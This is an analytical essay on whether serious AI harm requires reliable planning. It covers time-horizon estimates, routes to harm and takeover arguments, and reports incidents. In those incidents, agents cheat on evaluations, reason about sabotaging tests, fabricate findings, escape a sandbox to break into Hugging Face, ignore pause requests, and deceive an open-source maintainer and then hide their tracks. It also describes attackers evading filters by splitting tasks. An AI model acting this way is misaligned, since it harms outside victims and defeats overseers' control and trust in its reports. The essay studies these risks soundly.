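Opus 4.6 can do half of the 12-hour tasks, but it still seems to fail one in five tasks that take little more than an hour. Its 50% horizon is about 12 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, while its 80% horizon is less than 5 times as long. The estimates are noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon.

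Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and nobody knows how long a task agents can complete at that level. Ord reports that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give estimates of that length that differ by a factor of 20.

### Why the long values are unreliable

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Finding an agent's limit requires tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 61 hours.

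Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and on the human completion times. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single estimate.

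But equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

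Cheating causes the most trouble. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more than any other public model tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's result depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
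| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends past five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense for someone who wants the task done, but a successful exploit then counts as evidence of inability.

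### Acting alone outside the tests

Agents seem to handle shorter tasks inside AI companies than in METR's tests. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) collects figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of agents. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, and the people who set them know their field, so they would need less time than METR's contractors for the same work. These differences explain some of the gap, but Naam thinks it is too large for them to explain all of it.

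An agent that succeeds at a long task may still have had human help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found in November that AI models were responsible for most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but mainly as research assistants to people who were still in control. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

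METR updated its measurements later that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks but that models were weaker on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. So agents still have trouble with long tasks that no program can score, as they did with the NeurIPS papers.

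The length of a harmful task still offers some protection, as the low-risk argument claims, but less than LeCun's formula suggests. With a 12-hour half-life, an agent would complete a task that takes a person a 40-hour week about 10% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try several times. It would have practically no chance of completing a task that takes a person a year. If that 12-hour horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in under three years. This extrapolates from software tasks with clear answers, and it may not hold for harms that depend on judgment.

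## Does serious harm require reliable planning?

Language models' unreliability at long tasks protects people only from harms that require long tasks. An agent can wipe a hospital's records with one command, and a terrorist who already has a plan can ask a chatbot for help with a single step. Whether serious harm requires reliable planning by the model therefore depends on how the harm happens and who does the planning.

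| Route to harm | Planning it needs | Who plans |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Often a lot | The person using the model |
| An agent's mistake | None | Nobody |
| Many cheap attempts | A short plan, repeated | A person or the agent |
| Conduct copied from stories | Little to lie or threaten, more to follow through | The training text supplies the script |
| Persuasion at scale | Little for each message | Usually whoever runs the campaign |
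| Gradual transfer of decisions | None by the AI systems | Nobody, since many people choose separately |
| Takeover | Long, secret and against opponents | The AI systems |

### When a person does the planning

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. The first path doesn't require the model to plan, because someone who wants to cause an outbreak can choose the aim, divide up the work and ask the model for help with the parts they can't do.

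Dividing up the work can also get around a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, notes that users can sometimes obtain harmful output by breaking a request into smaller steps. Each step may look harmless when the model isn't given the whole plan. The model's weakness at planning gives no protection, because the user does the planning.

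A model's unreliability gives some protection against misuse. A person who relies on its answers has to notice the wrong ones, as the verifier does in LLM-Modulo. A trained biologist may see that a step in a laboratory procedure makes no sense, but a beginner may spend weeks on it and end up with nothing. A beginner who asks for malicious code only has to run it to see whether it works. Wrong answers should therefore hold back beginners more than experts, and hinder laboratory work more than writing malicious code.

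Attackers also face obstacles outside the model. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can keep people from getting the material for a biological weapon, however good the instructions those people have. Safeguards inside an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, are a weaker barrier because users can remove many of the safeguards.

### One bad action

An agent can also do serious damage by accident. People have fewer chances to step in when a system acts than when it only writes text for them to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

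The survey lists three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be. Criticality is the importance of the systems the agent works with, such as a power grid or a bank. Access covers the channels it can use to affect the world, such as the internet. Permissions are the actions people have authorised it to take, such as running code or moving money. All three apply equally to ordinary accidents, and none depends on how well the agent plans.

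An agent that makes one damaging mistake in 10,000 commands is very reliable by most standards. A company whose agents run a million commands a day would have about 100 damaging mistakes daily if nothing caught them. More reliable models don't necessarily reduce this number. AI systems became generally more reliable during 2025, and companies deployed many more of them as a result. If developers halve the error rate and companies then give agents ten times as much work, the number of mistakes rises fivefold.

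Some mistakes are hard to notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy work, exaggerated reports of success and nonsensical excuses for stopping early. These are one person's impressions, mostly of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on fairly hard tasks, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts and reports that it has finished could do a lot of harm without any plan to deceive.

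Outsiders can cause such failures on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them may follow them against its user's wishes. The attacker does the planning and uses the agent's permissions to carry out the plan.

### Many cheap attempts

Suppose an agent sends a forged login page to one employee at each of 30 companies, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%. In a test with a single target, the same agent would fail 19 times out of 20 and look almost harmless.

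We calculated the 79% by assuming that the attempts are independent. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives the limits when they aren't. If each of N attempts has a chance F of success, the chance of at least one success is between F and N × F, capped at 100%. For our 30 companies, that range is 5% to 100%.

The lowest value applies if all the companies use the same login software, so the forged page fools either all of them or none. In an intermediate case, the companies might fall into six groups of five, with each group using the same software. The chance is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, because the attacker has only six independent tries.

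The highest value applies if the attacker learns from its failures. Suppose the 30 companies bought the same device, and the manufacturer gave every device the same password, chosen from 20 known ones. An agent that doesn't know which password was chosen can try a different one on each of the first 20 devices. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success at the outset, but one of them is certain to work.

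| How the 30 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success | Average successes when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 79% | 1.9 |
| Six groups of five identical companies | 26% | 5.7 |
| All identical | 5% | 30 |
| A different password each time | 100% | 1.5 |

The average is 1.5 successes in every row. With correlation, successes happen on fewer occasions but in larger numbers. That lowers the odds for a thief who needs only one victim, but it is worse for a society that could cope with two break-ins but not 30 at once. Accidents can be correlated too, because agents that share a base model may all make the same mistake, although there is little evidence so far from systems in real use.

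Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. Bouke gives a formula for repeated attempts that can end in more than one way, which he uses to describe agents that overstep their limits. Let e be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the chance that it ends the campaign, either because it succeeds or because somebody stops the agent. If neither changes, the chance of success within K attempts is

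(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (e) and a further 10% chance that somebody stops the agent, the chance that an attempt ends the run (h) is 15%. The agent's chance of success within 30 attempts is then 33%, compared with 79% if nobody stops it. If the chance of being stopped is 1% per attempt, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and if it is 50%, 9% of the time.

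The low-risk argument has some support here, because an agent that plans badly will probably be noisier, and a noisy attacker is easier to stop. But this protection depends on somebody noticing the failures and responding, and 30 separate companies may not warn each other.

The same arithmetic applies when people run many copies of an agent for honest purposes. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that if many people run an agent that searches at random for solutions, the chance that at least one copy solves the task goes up, and so does the chance that at least one finds a solution that breaks an important rule.

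### Conduct copied from stories

Murray Shanahan has suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. A character can threaten people without the model having any wish to hurt them, because that character would write threats next. If a user talks about switching a chatbot off, the model can draw on the many science fiction stories in which a machine responds to being shut down.

An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". That chatbot could only write text, but an agent with an email account can send such a threat to someone. It matters little to the victim whether the agent is role-playing, so Shanahan doesn't find the role-play account of language models reassuring.

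In laboratory tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models then disabled a simulated oversight system and later made false statements about it. In another test, OpenAI's o3 generated reasoning about whether the task was an alignment test and whether to sabotage its own results in order to get deployed. That reasoning reads a lot like the literature on AI safety, and we can't tell from the text alone whether the model copied an idea or worked out a strategy. In either case, the test score would be wrong if the model acted on it.

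Copying is enough for harms that a script covers completely, such as a lie, a threat or the deletion of a log. Stories tend to skip the hard parts of longer schemes. A film can show a program escaping onto the internet in a few seconds, but a real program would have to rent computers and pass the provider's identity check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which models could not do this reliably. So an agent that follows a script may start a takeover plot that it cannot finish, but it can still do damage.

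### Persuasion and the transfer of decisions

Language models are good at writing short texts, including persuasive messages. Osogami describes three cases in which AI output misled people. A woman lost €830,000 to someone she believed was a famous actor, after seeing AI-generated photographs and news articles. A legal team filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A professor insisted on failing students because ChatGPT had wrongly identified their papers as its own. Criminals planned the first deception, and in the other two cases nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

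Persuasion also benefits from many attempts. If one person in 1,000 falls for a fraudulent message, sending it to a million people will produce about 1,000 victims. Correlation between attempts matters less here than in the break-ins, because the criminal cares about the total number of victims, and correlation doesn't change the average total.

The retrieval view also doesn't suggest that the messages will be unconvincing, since a model can capture the style of reliable writing without its accuracy. Training may widen the gap between persuasiveness and accuracy. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing people that it was right without making it more accurate. Steering an election or keeping one person deceived for years would take more than single messages, and none of these cases shows an AI system doing either alone.

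People could also lose control without any deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts people passively ceding control as loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining it. Baum's concept of a takeover catastrophe also includes people gradually handing over the economy to AI.

Imagine a bank that lets an AI system approve small loans and, when that goes well, larger ones. Its loan officers retire, and the bank doesn't replace them. Its competitors do the same because the system is cheaper. Ten years later, some of the system's decisions turn out to be bad, but switching it off would stop lending because nobody remembers how to assess a loan. Each choice made sense to the person who made it, and the AI system never planned anything.

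Unreliability should slow this route, because people are less likely to hand over work to a system that keeps failing. But they may judge a system by its average results, and they tend to trust answers that sound confident. The bank would then depend on a system that does well on ordinary loans and badly on unusual ones. The bank example is hypothetical, and there is less evidence for this route than for fraud or accidents.

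### What a takeover would take

The low-risk argument is strongest for takeover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
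- **Strategic awareness.** Those models show with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system with all three properties may have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that seeks power would work against the people who want to stop it, so planning matters much more for this kind of harm than for a wiped database.

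Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, (1) people will be able to build such systems at an affordable price, and (2) they will have a lot to gain from doing so. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to make than ones that do but still look attractive to use. (4) Some systems will seek power and cause, say, over a trillion dollars of damage. (5) Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities and got about 5% in 2021, then raised this to over 10% in 2022. He calls the estimate highly unstable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the odds at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess".

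In a later essay, Carlsmith says more about what planning has to involve. The system must be able to search for plans and choose between them, and its behaviour must come from that process. A language model might write a plan when asked without following one itself. The system must also stick to its plan, and it must consider plans that involve going rogue. Besides planning, it must care about results in the world, far enough ahead for seized power to be useful.

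Even then, going rogue has to look worthwhile to the AI system. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Suppose she values a successful theft at 10 points, failure at −20 and her present job at 0. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth −5 points on average, so she stays honest. She steals only if her chance of success is above two-thirds. An AI system that weighed its options like this might behave well only until it became reliable enough to succeed, so its good behaviour now would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

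An unreliable system might also misjudge its chances and try too early. The attempt would probably fail, and it would warn people, but it could still do harm.

The retrieval view bears most directly on whether a system sticks to its plan. A system that assembles probable text one piece at a time may drift from its plan over months, but Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of his conditions on planning and motivation. He expects future agents to meet nearly all of them, because companies want agents that can finish a week-long project or run a business. He is much less sure that these agents will judge going rogue to be worthwhile. An agent would be more likely to do so if it were so far ahead of other systems that it could take over in many ways with almost no risk of failure.

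The *International AI Safety Report 2026* breaks loss of control down differently, into sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and a setting that gives the system an opportunity. The capabilities include deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising tests, self-replicating and acting on long-term plans. The report found early signs of several of these in laboratories, but nothing close to the combination that loss of control would require over long periods in the real world. It concluded that current agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles.

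It came out in February 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its account of current systems is already dated. It also estimates that agents' time horizons double every seven months, which is slower than METR's newer estimate. The general point still seems right, since no agent has kept up a hidden plan against determined opponents for months. Nobody knows exactly what to watch for, though. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the warning signs one at a time, so it is unclear which combination would show that a system was approaching loss of control.

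Osogami proposes regulating long sequences of actions because he thinks they carry the extreme risk. He argues that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, but that nobody can be sure thousands or millions of actions chosen to work together are safe. In the simplest version of his proposal, agents may take T actions in a row without supervision only once people know that T − 1 actions carry very low risk. This makes sense for extinction, which no single command is likely to cause. It works less well for ordinary accidents, because a single command to delete a folder can be harmless or disastrous depending on what is in the folder.

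A forum essay that replies to Carlsmith argues that catastrophe doesn't require the AI system to plan or understand power, because people can do both. A state intelligence agency might have a system that is superb at hacking and manipulation but sets no goals of its own, and its officers could decide when to act and when to hide. If they used it to seize permanent power, nearly everyone else would be as helpless as they would be after an AI takeover. The essay's historical example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It had no aims of its own, and people spent years planning the attack.

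This seems right as a claim about what is possible. But Stuxnet took years of work and damaged one country's nuclear programme, which is far less than permanent power over everybody. The essay also accepts that one person can direct only so many systems. This limit matters more if the systems plan badly, because people then have to make every strategic decision themselves. Anyone who believes that models can't plan still has reason to worry about this route, though less than if the models could also do the planning.

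### Steady pursuit or a hot mess?

Carlsmith's systems fail in a particular way, by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models instead fail by being inconsistent. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if its answers are right on average but individually wrong.

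The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of open models called Qwen3. The tasks included hard science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. On all of them, the models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions might produce more scattered mistakes, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

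As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they apparently learned the target sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

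Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts. An agent often can't average its actions this way, because they change the world and it can't go back.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine carrying out a plan of its own. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They still expect problems from goals that people train into a model by mistake, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. The models in ImpossibleBench that cheated to pass impossible tests are consistent with this concern, since they pursued the goal of passing fairly steadily.

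In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that the paper measures incoherence only as a share of a model's error, so a model that almost never fails could score as extremely incoherent and still be very good at achieving its goals. He also thinks the results on model size tend to go against the paper's case, since errors in most experiments became more consistent or stayed the same as models grew.

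Suppose, for example, that the right answer to a question is A, and error is the squared distance between the given answer and A. The researchers used this as one of their measures.

| Answers in ten attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A five times, B five times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A eight times, B twice | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |
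| A eight times, B once, C once | 0.06 | 0.34 | 85% |

Whenever the model in the third row makes a mistake, it makes the same one, yet it scores almost as high as the model in the last row, whose mistakes differ. A system that behaved well in four of every five runs and sabotaged its task in the same way in the fifth would therefore look like a hot mess.

In the discussion below *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, people who identify themselves as the paper's researchers accept some of the criticism. One says that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and another apologises for sloppy parts of the blog post, which they have since revised. The second defends the main result, arguing that if a model pursues a goal nobody trained into it, high incoherence suggests that it won't pursue the same goal in every copy or at every moment,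 which would make coordination difficult. He adds that a scheming model would consistently reach the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias.

That reply works if the testers include the situations in which the model schemes. If it schemes in one situation in 1,000, most tests will not show it. Other critics also dispute the interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

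The finding about longer reasoning seems solid for the models of mid-2025 on tasks with clear answers, and it gives some support to doubts that such models could carry out a long plot. It offers little evidence about systems that rarely fail. It is also a problem for safety testing, because if an agent does something dangerous in 1% of its runs, 30 test runs will miss it about 74% of the time.

### What the retrieval view makes less likely

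The retrieval view implies a lower risk only of harms that require an AI system to follow a strategy by itself for a long time: takeover, lengthy concealment and continued resistance to shutdown. An agent that loses track of its plan or contradicts its own cover story will probably fail at these, and people will have a chance to notice. But this protection comes from unreliability, which further training has been reducing. If models become reliable enough to carry out these strategies, the protection disappears, even if they still work by approximate retrieval.

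A model's inability to plan reliably does little to prevent misuse by people who can plan and check its answers themselves. It also does little to prevent fraud, repeated attacks on targets that don't share warnings, or threats and lies copied from stories. Each of these needs only short pieces of competent work, which a retriever can supply.

Unreliability makes some harms worse. An agent with wide permissions does more damage the more mistakes it makes, and people who follow a model's medical or legal advice suffer directly from its errors. If people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, unreliability may slow the transfer, but it will also leave them depending on worse systems. Serious harm therefore doesn't always require reliable planning, though takeover does.

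## What do tests and incidents with real agents show?

By the end of 2026, agents had taken over simulated networks, broken into real companies and tried to trick strangers on the internet. These cases test the low-risk argument more directly than block-stacking does, but an agent's success can have several explanations. It may have planned well, it may have planned badly and kept trying until something worked, or people may have given it so much access that it needed little skill. Of these, only good planning would contradict the argument's view of what models can do, but persistence and careless permissions can still lead to harm that is unlikely according to the argument.

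AI companies usually release models with filters that block requests and replies that appear to involve help with hacking. Testers often switch the filters off to find out the most a model can do.

| Case | What people asked the agents to do | Filters | What the agents attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, April to December 2026 | Take over a network | Off | Simulated company networks |
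| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Break in and steal information | On, but the attackers got round them | About 30 real organisations |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Solve hacking puzzles, each agent on its own | Off | OpenAI's own systems and outside companies |
| The Institute's 122 test runs, July 2026 | Solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network | Off | Real people and projects, in 10 of the runs |

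The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts attempts and failures in its tests. Incidents usually lack such counts. We hear about an incident only if somebody notices and publishes it, so the known incidents are a selected sample. They can prove that something is possible, but not how often agents misbehave.

### Taking over a practice network

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from scouting to full control, and AISI estimates this would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

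A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that people who thought Mythos Preview was overhyped had often seen results for the early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5.

With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance. But the newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before, so the improvement is probably real.

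Under LeCun's formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step would be enough to double an agent's completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and no mistake were recoverable, an agent that finished 30% of the time would be getting 96.3% of its steps right. To finish 60% of the time, it would need to get 98.4% right.

Three attempts completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, so the seven that failed must have completed about 18 steps on average. An intruder that gets that far on a real network has done more than half of the steps and may be able to do a lot of damage.

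The agents could tell when a step worked, because it opened up new parts of the network. They also got further when AISI let them use more tokens, up to 100 million, so persistence explains part of the result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since an agent also has to remember what it found on one machine and see how to use it on another.

However, these networks were easy targets because the agents started with access, there were no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

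AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took just over five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Its typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

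Nobody at AISI had written a solution, so the models can't have found one in their training data. They may well have combined known techniques, but AISI also saw them form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools. This is planning in the ordinary sense, whatever process produces it.

The network had automatic protection but no people responding to the attack. AISI had turned off some of the usual security features for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or escape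 the notice of a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### A spying campaign with people in charge

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it describes as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful break-ins, or about one target in six if that means five.

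Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and a way to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to take.

The human attackers worked a small share of the hours but made most of the important decisions. They chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords and had the final say on what to steal. They had also built a program that divided each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and moved from one phase to the next. The 80 to 90% figure therefore measures how much labour the attackers saved, and is much weaker evidence of how well Claude could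 have planned a campaign.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign resembles LLM-Modulo, with the spies as the critics. A password is easy to check by trying it, so Claude's mistakes with passwords mattered little. It is harder to judge whether a document is valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and people made that judgment. This fits the retrieval view quite well. It also shows that a model that makes false claims can still be useful to attackers.

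The filters were on, since this was ordinary use of a commercial product. The attackers got round them by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and by giving Claude tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts. Its report is the main evidence for these events, and the company has an interest in showing that it catches attackers and that its model is capable.

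### Seven hundred agents and a misread scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of puzzles in which an agent must attack a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

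OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% took part. But over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, usually soon after they found it.

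The agents coordinated their work to a surprising degree. One sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own puzzle to run experiments whose results would help the others. Agents also blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

The agents' plan rested on a mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the puzzles. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

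The agents could see whether each command in the break-in worked, but they had no feedback on whether breaking in would help. As a result, they were very good at getting into other people's computers but wrong to think this would help. Kambhampati's distinction between taking actions and achieving a goal applies here, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks triggered the cheating. The 898 puzzles included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues explain that such a puzzle leads an agent to search widely for ways to cheat, much as the contradictory tests in ImpossibleBench did.

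Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Others hesitated and then gave in. One wrote that it shouldn't do real harm to outside systems, but it treated another agent's go-ahead, posted with a six-minute deadline, as permission and carried on. An agent that kept better track of who was entitled to give it instructions would have stopped, so in this case poor reliability made the harm worse.

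People made the attack easier. OpenAI had connected the agents' closed environments to a service that could reach the internet, and it hadn't switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere. Hugging Face users had left working passwords in public places. A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July didn't know what this meant. Still, the agents found several flaws that nobody had known about, so careless permissions are only part of the explanation.

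The numbers are somewhat uncertain because the researchers had only six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. They caught it making errors and worry that it may have exaggerated how well the agents worked together.

### An outage that nobody planned

On 4 July, a week before the attack, agents at OpenAI used the internal service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July.

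Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents wanted the service to fail, and they were relying on it themselves. They were already using it in ways OpenAI hadn't allowed, so the outage wasn't purely an accident, but causing it took no plan or hacking skill. The outage did little harm because the service only supplied software to agents. The same flood of requests could do serious harm if it reached a system that a hospital depends on.

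The repair also shows that people can fix the damage without finding its cause. Rebuilding the service accidentally wiped the message board, but OpenAI's security team hadn't understood what the board was for, and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with filters off and internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

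| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. The agents' other attempts to deceive people also failed.

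This comes closest of these cases to what Baum and Carlsmith worry about, because the agent adapted its deception to its targets' reactions. But it did this for at most four days, and an ordinary code review stopped it. A takeover would need the same skills for far longer, against people who were watching for signs of deception. AISI also can't be sure when the agent was treating its targets as real and when it was treating them as part of a fictional test.

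AISI partly blames its own set-up. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution, as with the puzzles that OpenAI's agents couldn't solve. The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

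The percentages are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe, because each had about nine runs. A model that misbehaves in one run out of 20 has a 63% chance of doing nothing wrong in nine.

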